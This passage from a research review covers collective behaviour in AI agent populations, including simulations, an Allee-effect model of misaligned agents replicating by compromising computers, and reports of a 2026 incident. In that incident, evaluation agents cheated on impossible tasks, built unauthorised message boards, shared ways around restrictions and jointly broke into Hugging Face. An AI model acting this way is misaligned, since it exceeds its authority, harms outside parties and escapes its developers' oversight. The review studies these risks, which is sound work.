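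- They changed the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, from 0.1 to 0.5 for two models. The curves barely moved.
- They tried five introductions to the prompt with three models. The S shape survived, but β and h changed enough to move some opinion pairs across the limit. All five versions kept the same list, so this check doesn't address the missing option.
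- They varied the group from 20 to 500 agents with three models. Conformity stayed the same or rose slightly in larger groups, and bias tended to fall, so large groups may get stuck more easily.

The basic effect therefore seems fairly secure for this kind of set-up, but the percentages of opinion pairs that can trap a group are less so because they depend partly on the wording.

### Harmful traders in larger societies

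The conformity formula gives its tipping point as a ratio, so if 20 stubborn agents can tip a group of 50, it takes 800 to tip a group of 2,000. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this ratio stays constant as a society grows.

They simulated a financial market for 30 days. Agents exchange messages over a network and trade, and their trades change the prices that everyone sees. In the main scenario, the harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, in which they buy an asset, talk up its price and sell it to those who believed them. Each day has a severity score:

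severity = min{ q/0.55, max(d/0.21, L/0.85) }

where q is how far the harmful messages have spread, d is how far the price has been knocked off course, and L is the strain on liquidity, the ease of buying and selling. A run counts as a collapse if severity reaches 1 on any day. This requires widespread harmful messages together with serious disruption to prices or liquidity. The researchers chose the three cutoffs for the simulator and don't offer them as standards for real markets.

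They ran the model 12 times for each combination of size and share of harmful agents, and estimated the critical share, at which half the runs collapse.

| Agents in the society | Critical share of harmful agents | Number of harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

They summarise the trend with a power law:

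critical share ∝ N^(−0.222)

Each doubling of the society lowers the critical share by about 14% but raises the number of harmful agents needed by about 71%.

The evidence is weakest for the largest societies. At 1,000 and 2,000 agents, the critical share equals the highest share that Zhang and colleagues tried, so exactly six of the 12 runs collapsed there. With so few runs, the true collapse rate at that share could be from about 21% to 79%. When they resampled their runs to measure the uncertainty, only 3,726 of 10,000 resamples gave a critical share for all six sizes. Using every resample, they put the exponent between 0.15 and 0.28.

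They also tested their equations by leaving out one size at a time and predicting its critical share from the other five. The power law's predictions were off by about 10% on average. Most of these predictions were for sizes between known ones, which is easier than extending the trend. Fitting the line to the five smaller societies and extending it to 2,000 agents gives about 2.6%, compared with the 2.2% the researchers found.

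A more ambitious prediction did badly. Zhang and colleagues measured how severity changed with society size when the number of harmful agents stayed fixed, and used this to predict the critical share without looking at any critical shares. They got the direction of the trend right, but their predictions were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. For 2,000 agents, they predicted a critical share of 1.1%. Assuming that size makes no difference was more accurate, with an average error of a factor of about 1.2. The researchers can therefore describe the trend better than they can derive it from the milder disruption before a collapse.

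Language models also control very few of the agents in these societies, at most five of 100 and ten of 2,000, and fixed rules control the rest. Every five days, the language model returns a few settings, such as how hard to promote the asset. When the researchers removed the language models, the critical share still fell, from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3% at 1,000. This suggests that the size effect comes from the trading rules, the network and the market, but the evidence is not conclusive. The comparison used only six runs per condition, and the uncertainty range for each version's trend includes zero. Either way, the results are mainly about rule-based traders, and the researchers leave societies run entirely by language models to future work.

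Zhang and colleagues also found that doubling the average number of connections between agents lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents conform more had no clear effect. This is consistent with the results of De Marzo and colleagues, whose agents all see one another, so a message already reaches everyone. Agents' willingness to believe a harmful message matters less when most of them never hear it. In another scenario, harmful agents traded with themselves to fake demand, and no run came close to collapse even when they made up 12% of the society.

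### When gossip stops working

Safeguards can also fail as a population grows. In a small group, agents that cheat may soon find that everyone has heard about it. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, try to predict the size at which such a mechanism stops working, without first running the large population. They break its effect into parts:

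E(N) = Σ q_j(N) × Δ_j(N) + interactions

For each route j by which information can influence decisions, q_j is the share of decisions the information reaches, and Δ_j is how much it changes those decisions. A researcher can often work out q_j from the program's code and can measure Δ_j by giving a language model one decision at a time. If any part of the total is unknown, Wu and Xiao decline to predict the total.

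Suppose the victim of a cheat tells f other agents, and each remembers the report for τ rounds. At any moment, the number of agents who hold a report about a given cheat is roughly proportional to f × τ. The chance that the cheat's next partner is among them is proportional to fτ/N. Gossip fails when this chance drops below some fixed level, so the population size at which it fails should be

N_c ∝ f × τ

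Under this rule, N_c should grow in proportion to fτ, with an exponent of 1, but Wu and Xiao measured an exponent of 0.245 in their first test. Each agent could hold only 20 reports, and the exponent was probably low because new reports pushed out old ones early. Wu and Xiao then removed the memory limit, changed how they defined failure, and registered the new test before running it. This time the exponent was 1.00, with an uncertainty of 0.97 to 1.04. A system that told six agents for ten rounds failed at about 63 agents, as did one that told three agents for 20 rounds. Because they made two changes at once, the second test supports the rule for agents with unlimited memory but doesn't prove that the memory limit caused the low exponent in the first test.

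All of these agents followed fixed rules. In a related rule-based experiment, each victim told four other agents about the cheat. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions for which relevant gossip was available fell from 75% to 1.3%. With a public record visible to everyone, the share stayed near 93% and the effect on cheats hardly changed. Wu and Xiao also ran a small society of language-model agents with one agent programmed to cheat. Gossip led to ten refusals to cooperate among eight agents, but reached none of the 945 decisions among 64 agents.

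Wu and Xiao wrote down several predictions before running the tests:

- They predicted 20 results for a public program that simulates repeated games, and all 20 were exactly right. The program involved no chance, so this confirms that they had read the code and done the arithmetic correctly.
- They predicted how a DeepSeek model would treat a partner whom three participants had reported, when the prompt gave those three as a percentage of a larger or smaller population. They expected it to give to the partner 40% of the time for a population of 40 and 68% for a population of 200, within 20 points either way. It gave 50% and 71% of the time.
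- They predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would ignore the stated population in the same test. It did not, and the prediction failed on every criterion. Follow-up tests suggested that the model reacted sharply once the percentage passed a certain level.
- They applied their method to another team's published model with limited memory. They got the shape of the result right, but the population at which behaviour changed was two to two and a half times what they had predicted.

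The two language-model tests changed only the population stated in the prompt, so they are evidence of how a model responds to a stated number, not of what happens in larger groups. Nobody outside the team registered the predictions. Still, the testing is the best in the four papers, because Wu and Xiao could not adjust a prediction to fit the result and they published the predictions that failed. Their results suggest that the method predicts well which mechanisms will weaken as the population grows, but only roughly when.

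### Agents that recruit more agents

All of these models keep the number of agents fixed during a run. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask when a population of misaligned agents would grow on its own by breaking into computers and using them to run more agents. They use the strong Allee effect, an idea from ecology in which a species that depends on cooperation dies out if its population is below a certain size and grows if it is above that size.

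Let N be the number of agents, and measure time in attempts to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction μ of the agents is lost during each attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. Then

dN/dt = N[κ p(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is above μ/κ and shrinks if it is below. If agents work alone, p doesn't depend on N, and no population is large enough to make incapable agents spread. If they cooperate, p can rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, in which each further level costs several times more work but solves a constant fraction of the remaining cases. With pooled work proportional to N, this gives

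p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−g)

where p_ref is the success rate of a group of size N_ref that somebody has tested, and g is the gain from collaboration. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady, and g is 0.035. If a success adds one agent for every two existing ones, and a tenth of the agents are lost during each attempt, a group of 16 shrinks by about 5% per attempt on average. Doubling the group raises the success rate only to about 12%, so it still shrinks. The formula puts the threshold at about 463 agents. A larger group would grow even though no individual agent was more capable.

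The number 463 is very sensitive to g, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/g. Crawley and Tanaka estimated g from results that OpenAI published for groups of one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else in the example unchanged, the critical population would be about 1,780 if g were 0.025 and about 90 if it were 0.069.

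Whether a threshold exists depends on some of the assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka consider a case where communication limits how much work a large group can do. With their example numbers, the threshold rises to about 550, but if g is below about 0.026, no population ever grows. If crowding makes large groups less effective, growth happens only between about 760 and 2,600 agents. The equation also assumes that a successful break-in yields new agents in proportion to the existing population. If it yielded a fixed number instead, losses would eventually overtake additions, and the population could not grow without limit however well the agents cooperated.

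Crawley and Tanaka say that their "toy theory" is not meant to make precise predictions about real populations. They did not test it on data left out of the fitting. For each setting, they fixed the curve at the one-agent result and chose g to fit the two remaining points, and they acknowledge that many other curves would fit equally well and give very different results for larger groups. The benchmark also measures a different task, since exploiting a known flaw is only one step in setting up a new agent that can recruit others.

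The derivation is still a possibility proof, though it uses algebra instead of a simulation. It shows that if cooperation raises the success rate enough and successes scale with the population, a small group can die out while a larger group of identical agents grows. To make this a conditional prediction about a particular AI model, researchers would have to measure how often groups of several sizes succeed in a sealed test network, how many agents each success adds, and how quickly defenders remove them. They could then, for example, fit the curve to groups of up to 64 agents and check it against a group of 256.

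## Whether simulated results carry over to deployed agents

Researchers who have measured how groups of agents behave in a sealed test network still need validation to learn whether agents outside it behave the same way. Validation means checking a model against evidence about the system it represents. That evidence may concern the individual agents, the mechanism that connects them, or the outcome for the group. Most published work on validating language-model simulations is about simulated people.

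### How researchers check simulated people

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of their review, examined 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents stand in for people. They found that 22 relied mainly on subjective assessments, and 15 of these used nothing else. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, describe the 22 as relying on "believability". That term is a little too narrow because, while some researchers asked raters whether the agents seemed human, others argued that the results resembled a familiar social pattern, such as people staying at home during an epidemic.

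Rating whether simulated text seems human is a weak check because untrained raters struggle to tell AI text from human text. Some researchers had a language model do the rating, which is circular. Checking whether a simulation reproduces familiar patterns, such as echo chambers, is also weak because the language model may be repeating what social scientists have already published.

About half of the studies did include an objective comparison with outside data, but it often tested the wrong thing. If a researcher wants to know whether a ranking algorithm divides the users of a social network, it doesn't help much to show that the simulated posts are written like real ones. Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run. (One person classified all the studies, as Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge, so another reader might have arrived at slightly different counts.)

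Cost is one reason for the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps. At June 2025 prices, one run cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a stronger one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the stronger one, although they give the second figure as half a million.

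Larooij and Törnberg argue more broadly that these simulations fit neither of two respectable kinds of model. Some models, like Schelling's, are simple enough that anyone can follow how they produce their results. Others, like the Austrian forecasters', are complicated but tied closely to data. Language-model agents are too opaque for the first kind, and researchers seldom calibrate them beyond adjusting the prompt, which rules out the second. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such models apparently contribute "neither theoretical insights nor empirical findings" to social science.

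This is convincing for studies that claim to explain how human societies work, but too strong for possibility proofs, because a counterexample refutes a general claim even if nobody understands how it came about. Larooij and Törnberg themselves see a role for these simulations in the early stages of developing a theory.

### Levels of plausibility

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for describing what a simulation contributes, in which each level adds one part to the model. In their account, a model has up to four parts: a simulation (S), a target phenomenon that it should produce (T), the modeller's intent (I) and evidence (E). The intent includes a hypothesis about what causes the phenomenon and a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the world.

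| Level | Parts | Example from Zhao and colleagues | What a study of the forty pharmacies would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules | Forty purchasing agents and a wholesaler that run without errors |
| 1 | S, T | Language models playing the prisoner's dilemma or poker | A definition of a shortage, and runs that produce one |
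| 2 | S, T, I | Schelling's board | A hypothesis that late deliveries cause over-ordering, and a statement of what each simulated part represents |
| 3 | S, T, I, E | Artificial Anasazi | Real delivery records, or runs in which the deliveries arrive on time |

A Level 1 model can be enough to compare AI models, and may even forecast well, just as a barometer helps to predict rain without causing it. But it gives no basis for predicting what would happen if the wholesaler started rationing, because the modeller hasn't specified what causes the shortage.

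Most experiments in which AI agents share a fishery belong at Level 1, close to the game-playing studies that Zhao and colleagues put there. The researchers define collapse precisely and record which AI models avoid it. To reach Level 2, they would have to say which real resource the fish represent and what causes the collapse. The researchers in the energy-reserve experiment went further by changing demand relative to renewal to test an explanation. However, they did not say which real reserve theirs represents.

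The levels are hard to apply consistently. Two of the researchers independently rated 15 studies from Larooij and Törnberg's review, then clarified the rules and rated them again. In the second round, their agreement measured by weighted kappa (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.503 for claims about individual agents but only 0.255 for claims about the group. They turned the scale into a checklist, which seems a better use for it.

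Level 3 status is also a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, as Zhao and colleagues admit. They place Artificial Anasazi at Level 3 and credit it with reproducing the abandonment of the valley, although its simulated population never disappeared.

The rating exercise did show that several researchers had made the same mistake of treating tests of individual agents as support for a claim about the group. In one study, for example, agents shared news in keeping with their assigned personalities, and the researchers took this as support for their account of how fake news spreads through a population.

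### What small changes do to the results

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a result can depend on details that researchers rarely report. Its language-model agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

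Researchers told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, varying only whether this description was a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The researchers ran each condition 30 times with GPT-5.2. When both players had the bulleted list, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often than when both had the paragraph. The same kind of change altered the cooperation rate by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2.

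Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which repeated interaction magnifies a small difference. Their games against a program that always cooperates help show how much of the difference existed from the start. Against it, an agent earns 3 points a round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Agents with the table earned 2 points a round more than agents with the paragraph, which is possible only if the table agents almost always defected and the paragraph agents almost always cooperated. The bulleted agents earned 1.46 points a round less than the table agents, so they must have defected in about 27% of rounds.

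The layout therefore affected choices even when the opponent couldn't react. For the bulleted version, the gap in cooperation was about 27 points against the program and 76 points when two agents played each other. A spiral of retaliation would explain the larger gap, though these averages can't confirm it.

Other changes had less effect. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative. Presenting the history of earlier rounds differently usually changed cooperation by less than ten points.

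Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation, and measured the share of interactions between agents in the same camp. This share was 46% when the starting network was least sorted by opinion, and 54% on each of two slightly more sorted networks. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%. Changing how often agents were active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference.

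Real social networks differ in how sorted they are, so if an echo chamber forms only on a sorted network, the claim holds only for sorted networks. But the choice between a bulleted list and a paragraph in a prompt doesn't correspond to anything in human society. If that choice changes the result of a simulation of people, the result depends on how the researcher wrote the prompt.

In the audit that Ye and colleagues propose, researchers would vary the design, including the AI model, the network and the population size, and would also present the same design in different words and formats. Before testing, they would state their claim and what would count as preserving it. They would then report which changes they tried, which findings held, which shifted and what they left untested. The amount of testing would depend on the claim, with the least for an exploratory study and the most for one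 that recommends a policy.

Li and Tao warn that interaction protocols, scheduling and starting information can dominate results. They base this on existing simulators rather than an experiment of their own, but a simple example shows that scheduling alone can decide an outcome. Suppose the drug wholesaler has 1,000 boxes, and each of the forty purchasing agents orders 20, or 60 if it sees fewer than 400 left. If all forty check the stock at the same moment, they order 800 boxes and leave 200. If they order one at a time, the stock drops below 400 after the 31st order. The next agents ask for 60 boxes each, and the last two get nothing.

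The information agents start with can matter as much. A researcher who writes "a lorry has broken down" into every prompt makes all forty agents learn about the delay at once. An agent at a real pharmacy might learn of it only when a delivery fails to arrive. In Li and Tao's terms, the researcher has confused the availability of information with awareness of it.

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should limit their claims to what they have validated. They mainly worry that language models behave like an "average persona", with too little variation between agents. In a number-choosing game, for instance, GPT-4 reproduced people's favourite answers of 33, 50 and 66 but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Of 21 studies they reviewed, most compared simulated behaviour with real data, but fewer than half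 checked how much the simulated behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

Wu and colleagues recommend reporting variation alongside averages, and checking it more thoroughly when the research question depends on differences between individuals. If the agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad patterns in the group's behaviour. Wu and colleagues add that reproducing a past event may not be a fair test of prediction even if researchers remove the names and dates, since a model can sometimes identify the event from the prompt.

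### When AI agents are the subject

Much of Larooij and Törnberg's objection does not apply when the simulated agent is the same software that a company deploys, because the agent does not need to be calibrated against people. The agent is still opaque, although researchers can sometimes summarise its choices with a simple formula, as in the conformity model.

Like stereotypes and hallucination, some of these defects are useful findings when the subject is AI agents rather than people. Larooij and Törnberg mention a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes swayed the agents more than they sway people. That is a flaw in a model of Reddit's users, but it would be useful to know about AI agents that rate products or choose suppliers.

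Low variation among agents is another example. If all forty pharmacies use the same AI model, their agents may respond to a late delivery in nearly the same way, and this similarity could help cause the shortage. Making the simulated agents as varied as human pharmacists would hide the problem. They should instead vary as much as the deployed agents do, which may be more than in the current simulator if pharmacies use different models or instructions.

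Sensitivity to layout also means something different here, because companies write instructions for their agents and may format them as paragraphs, lists or tables. If layout changes how often agents over-order, that is a fact about the target system, and the researcher needs to find out which layouts pharmacies use. A study that tested only one layout still can't support a claim about the others.

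The criticisms about single runs, tests of individual agents and scheduling still fully apply. For example, a simulator that makes AI agents take turns may produce a shortage that wouldn't happen if they all ordered at once.

Researchers also have to make sure that the simulated and deployed agents use the same software, which takes more than matching the name of the model. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies serving language models over the internet may add hidden instructions and filters. The deployed purchasing agent may also have its own memory, prompt and other software around the model.

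### What still separates the simulator from deployment

An exact copy of a deployed agent can behave differently in different surroundings. Li and Tao note that the same population can produce different outcomes under different pricing, enforcement or voting rules. If a simulated pharmacy can return unsold drugs for free, over-ordering costs it nothing, whereas a real pharmacy may have to throw away expired stock. That loss won't necessarily deter the agent, which may keep over-ordering until the pharmacist notices the bill and changes its instructions. A realistic simulation therefore has to include both the cost of wasted stock and the pharmacist's response to it.

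The simulator may also give agents the wrong tools or leave out safeguards. Real ordering software might reject any order more than 50% above a pharmacy's usual amount. The agents in the example above could then order at most 1,200 boxes at the start of a panic, compared with 2,400 if each asked for 60. A simulation without this limit makes a shortage look more likely than it is. But a deployed agent might also order from a second wholesaler, which would spread the shortage further than the simulation suggests. Safeguards also need testing with the whole group of agents, because a manager who can review one unusual order carefully may approve forty without reading any.

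Most of the experiments described so far used copies of one AI model, but a real market may contain several models, older software and people. Results for one model can be a poor guide to others, as the gap between 77 points and 1 point in Ye and colleagues' experiment shows. Averaging results across models doesn't solve the problem, because agents may act differently in a mixed group. In Emergence World, for example, Grok agents broke far fewer rules when they shared a simulation with other models.

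Li and Tao warn that a small simulated population may leave out the rare or highly connected members who start a chain reaction. Suppose one purchasing agent in 100 has a faulty setting that makes it order far too much. A random group of forty has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such agent (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), while a market of 2,000 pharmacies would contain about 20. Chance also has a bigger effect in small groups, so a difference between the results of two policies in a small simulation may disappear in a large population.

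An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. Wu and colleagues' point about disguised historical events suggests that changing the names in a prompt won't always prevent this. Five fishers sharing one lake is a textbook problem, and an agent that recognises it may recall the recommended solution, but might miss the resemblance when it shares computing capacity with other companies' agents. Recognition could cause a simulation to understate the risk if the agent behaves well because it expects an assessment, or overstate it if the agent treats the situation as fiction and plays a villain.

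Researchers can look for this effect by changing the story while keeping the rules and rewards the same, for instance by replacing the fish with computing time. If the agents behave differently, the description matters, but researchers still wouldn't know why. If the agents behave the same way, they might still have recognised both versions as tests. Searching an agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests can also miss this, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

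Finally, companies often replace AI models within months, and Zhao and colleagues note that they don't always announce a change. Researchers can keep an open model unchanged, but pharmacies can still switch to another. A result that depends on how one model behaves may therefore be out of date before anyone can use it. Results that come mainly from the environment, such as the threshold in the energy-reserve experiment, should last longer.

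### From possibility towards forecast

Suppose a researcher has watched forty simulated purchasing agents empty the warehouse once. That run is already a possibility proof, and each of the following steps would support a stronger claim.

1. Vary the assumptions. The researcher should first write down the claim and what would count against it, then change one thing at a time. Some changes should test the set-up, such as the wording of the prompts and the order in which agents act. Others should test the explanation, for example by delivering on time or replacing the agents with a fixed ordering rule. If the shortage disappears when the wholesaler rations the drug, then "no rationing" becomes one of the conditions of the prediction. If it disappears when a bulleted list becomes a paragraph, the claim covers only agents with the list, unless further tests show otherwise.

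2. Repeat the runs and report their spread. If 27 of 30 runs end in a shortage, the true rate for that version of the simulator is probably between 73% and 98%. Thirty runs without a shortage wouldn't show that one is impossible, because a failure with a 10% chance per run would go unseen in about 4% of such sets. The researcher should report the rate for every version tried. If the rates range from 20% to 97%, their average means little until someone knows which versions resemble real pharmacies. Repeating one version a thousand times would make its own rate more precise without answering that question.

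3. Predict an unseen case in advance. The researcher might choose sixty pharmacies, two AI models and a three-day delay, a combination that nobody has run. Before running it, they should record the expected rate of shortages and the margin of error with someone outside the team. They should also record a simple alternative, such as assuming that the rate will match that of the most similar case already tested. Beating this alternative would be evidence that the explanation adds something. A success here supports a conditional prediction about the simulator, but not yet one about real pharmacies.

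4. Compare the simulation with deployed agents. The researcher could give simulated agents the stock and delivery records that deployed agents received, and check whether they place similar orders. The next comparison would be between groups, to see whether orders from different pharmacies rise together after a late delivery, by how much, and for how long. Nobody should cause a medicine shortage to test a model, but short delays happen anyway and would provide many smaller tests.

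In a project described by Zhao and colleagues, a university's emergency planners spent a year helping to design simulations with language-model agents. They doubted the simulations' predictions even when the agents behaved believably, and began to trust them more after the researchers made this last kind of comparison, testing the predictions against a real graduation ceremony. But the planners judged the match partly by experience and intuition. The researcher studying pharmacies would have stronger evidence if the team agreed beforehand how close the simulated orders had to be to the real ones.

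If the simulation matches what happens after one-day and two-day delays, it supports a conditional prediction for delays of about that length. Applying it to a two-week delay would be a guess, because pharmacists and wholesalers might step in. To turn the prediction into a forecast, the researcher must add a date and estimate how likely the conditions are by then. If the pharmacies switch to a new AI model in the meantime, the researcher must repeat the comparison with the new agents before relying on the forecast.

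## What observed behaviour of AI populations adds

In 2026 investigators documented two groups of deployed AI agents that had organised themselves without permission, and a social network for AI agents gave researchers millions of posts to analyse. Such evidence affects possibility proofs, conditional predictions and forecasts differently.

Suppose a real wholesaler runs out of a drug because forty AI purchasing agents over-ordered after a late delivery. This shows that the failure is possible for that wholesaler and those agents, without any argument that a simulator resembles the world. Concluding that it could happen at another wholesaler still requires an inductive step, like Sugden's from Baltimore to Cleveland.

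If the stated conditions held, the shortage is also one trial of a conditional prediction. It tests a forecast only if somebody made one beforehand, so a modeller can't claim a successful forecast by later pointing to a similar shortage in an old simulation.

We can't calculate a rate from a single shortage unless we know how many opportunities there were for one. The rate was 20% if five wholesalers with such customers had late deliveries that year, and 0.2% if 500 did. Newspapers rarely report that a warehouse stayed full, so the number of failures is usually easier to find than the number of opportunities.

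### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong, and METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

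Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. Several noticed they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages they all used. On 8 July, one agent posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

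The agents divided up the work of cheating. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to end the volunteers' runs. Much of this effort was wasted. The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records for cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using such a check.

On 11 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information about the scorer. About 700 took part. Early the next day a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest.

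The incident proves that agents can find one another and jointly attack an outside company even though their developer meant to isolate them. METR judges that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. But the incident does not clearly refute the claim that agents that pass individual tests are safe as a group, because many of these agents were trying to cheat before they found the message board. Testing one agent with an impossible task might have revealed the fault, though not its scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the models were running under reduced safeguards. About 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

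Some of the observed behaviour resembles simulation results. In Rehm's fishery, one sentence of framing could greatly increase agents' willingness to vote for their own removal. At OpenAI, agents urged reluctant volunteers to go ahead for the good of the group, and at least two apparently agreed. However, many volunteers thought they had already forfeited a passing score, so they had little left to lose. The fishery and energy-reserve agents often took too much from a shared resource, but METR noticed no free-riding on the message board.

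### What METR could say about causes

METR identified several conditions that contributed to the incident. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, which pushed agents towards cheating. The tasks also gave agents a reason to explore the shared store. OpenAI launched a great many agents at once, some with enough computing budget to run for days, which made it possible for them to organise large projects.

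The investigators also had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI analysts judged that 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, and that 21 wanted to help their peers. These figures are provisional because METR had no time to check the AI analysts' work in detail. The analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR warns that they made errors and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

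The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR thinks a full inquiry, one that covers training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may have played a part, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

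OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so METR could not find out which conditions were necessary by rerunning it with solvable tasks or with a store that kept the agents apart. A simulation is better suited to answering that question.

### Three percentages from one attack

The percentage of agents that were attackers varies widely depending on which agents we count. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, so we assume between 20,000 and 90,000 in the first row.

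| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched | About 1–4% |
| The roughly 1,200 that used the main message board by 13 July | About 58% |
| The 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | Over 90% |

The last row shows how likely an agent was to join if it was already on the board. But the 533 agents weren't independent trials, because they read the same messages and nearly all ran the same model. We can therefore learn little from them about how often another group would turn to an attack. To estimate that, we would need to count comparable evaluations, including the ones in which nothing happened.

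There is better evidence that the unauthorised communication can recur. Agents were already using a message board on 26 June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July. After OpenAI launched new agents on 7 July, two more boards appeared within about 26 hours, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI executives said agents had also left one another messages during training in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). This suggests that these models readily create message boards when they share such a store, but we don't know how many similar runs produced no boards.

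Participation in the attack also rose abruptly, from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files. The jump looks like a tipping point in the conformity model, and one agent did give its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But the agents also learned that the attack was working, which could have persuaded them regardless of what the others were doing. An experiment could separate the two effects by telling every agent that the attack was working but only half of them that others had joined.

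One of the investigators later wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). An expert's surprise suggests that the event was informative, but it doesn't replace a recorded forecast. The attack doesn't test the conformity study's undated warning about more capable models. It also doesn't test Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, because their agents multiply by taking over computers, whereas the agents on the message board recruited others that OpenAI had already launched.

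The next incident could test a forecast such as a 30% probability that, by the end of 2027, another developer will report at least 100 agents communicating through an unauthorised channel. But the result would depend partly on whether developers disclose such incidents.

### When agents act together

*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the Hugging Face incident with another involving OpenAI's agents. Agents doing web research were supposed only to read pages, but from May 2026 they found a way to write on a disused German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

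Simon comes from crisis informatics, the study of how people use communication technology in disasters. When people's usual channels fail, they gather on whatever still works, form new groups, invent conventions and often make sacrifices to help strangers. He finds the same outward behaviour among the agents but doesn't claim that they felt any sense of emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face labelled messages HOLD or VETO to manage shared equipment, and some began signing their messages cryptographically because anyone could post under any name. The comparison is weaker for the wiki, where his sources document no leaders or self-sacrifice.

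He suggests that populations of agents act together when they share a pressing task and have no approved way to coordinate. He contrasts both incidents with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gives its members no common task. One study found that most comments there have no argumentative connection to what they answer. He also points out that pressure alone isn't enough. On Silo-Bench, which tests whether agents can combine information that each holds separately, agents communicated actively but often failed to reach a correct joint answer. In the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more never succeeded.

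This is a reasonable hypothesis, but both incidents became public because agents had organised, so we can't tell from them how often agents under similar pressure don't organise. Both also involved one company's agents, and Simon says they aren't independent replications. The Hugging Face evaluation shows that his conditions aren't sufficient. If at least 20,000 agents were spread evenly across the tasks, at least 6,000 had an impossible task and no approved channel, yet only about 1,200 used the main board. Many of the others may never have found it.

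The lack of an approved channel may not be necessary either, because agents that have one might organise even more easily. Researchers could test both parts of the hypothesis by giving some groups solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and giving half of the groups in each condition an approved channel.

Simon also separates how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authority. The agents coordinated well enough to attack a company while sharing a false belief about the scorer. They confirmed this belief to one another, but this added no evidence because none of them had seen the supposed check.

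### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, except that its accounts are supposed to belong to AI agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed its first eight months, with about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. (De Marzo was also first author of the conformity study.)

Much of the activity resembles that of people online. A few posts attract very long discussions while most attract little attention, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. The clearest difference is in voting:

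average upvotes ∝ comments^0.79

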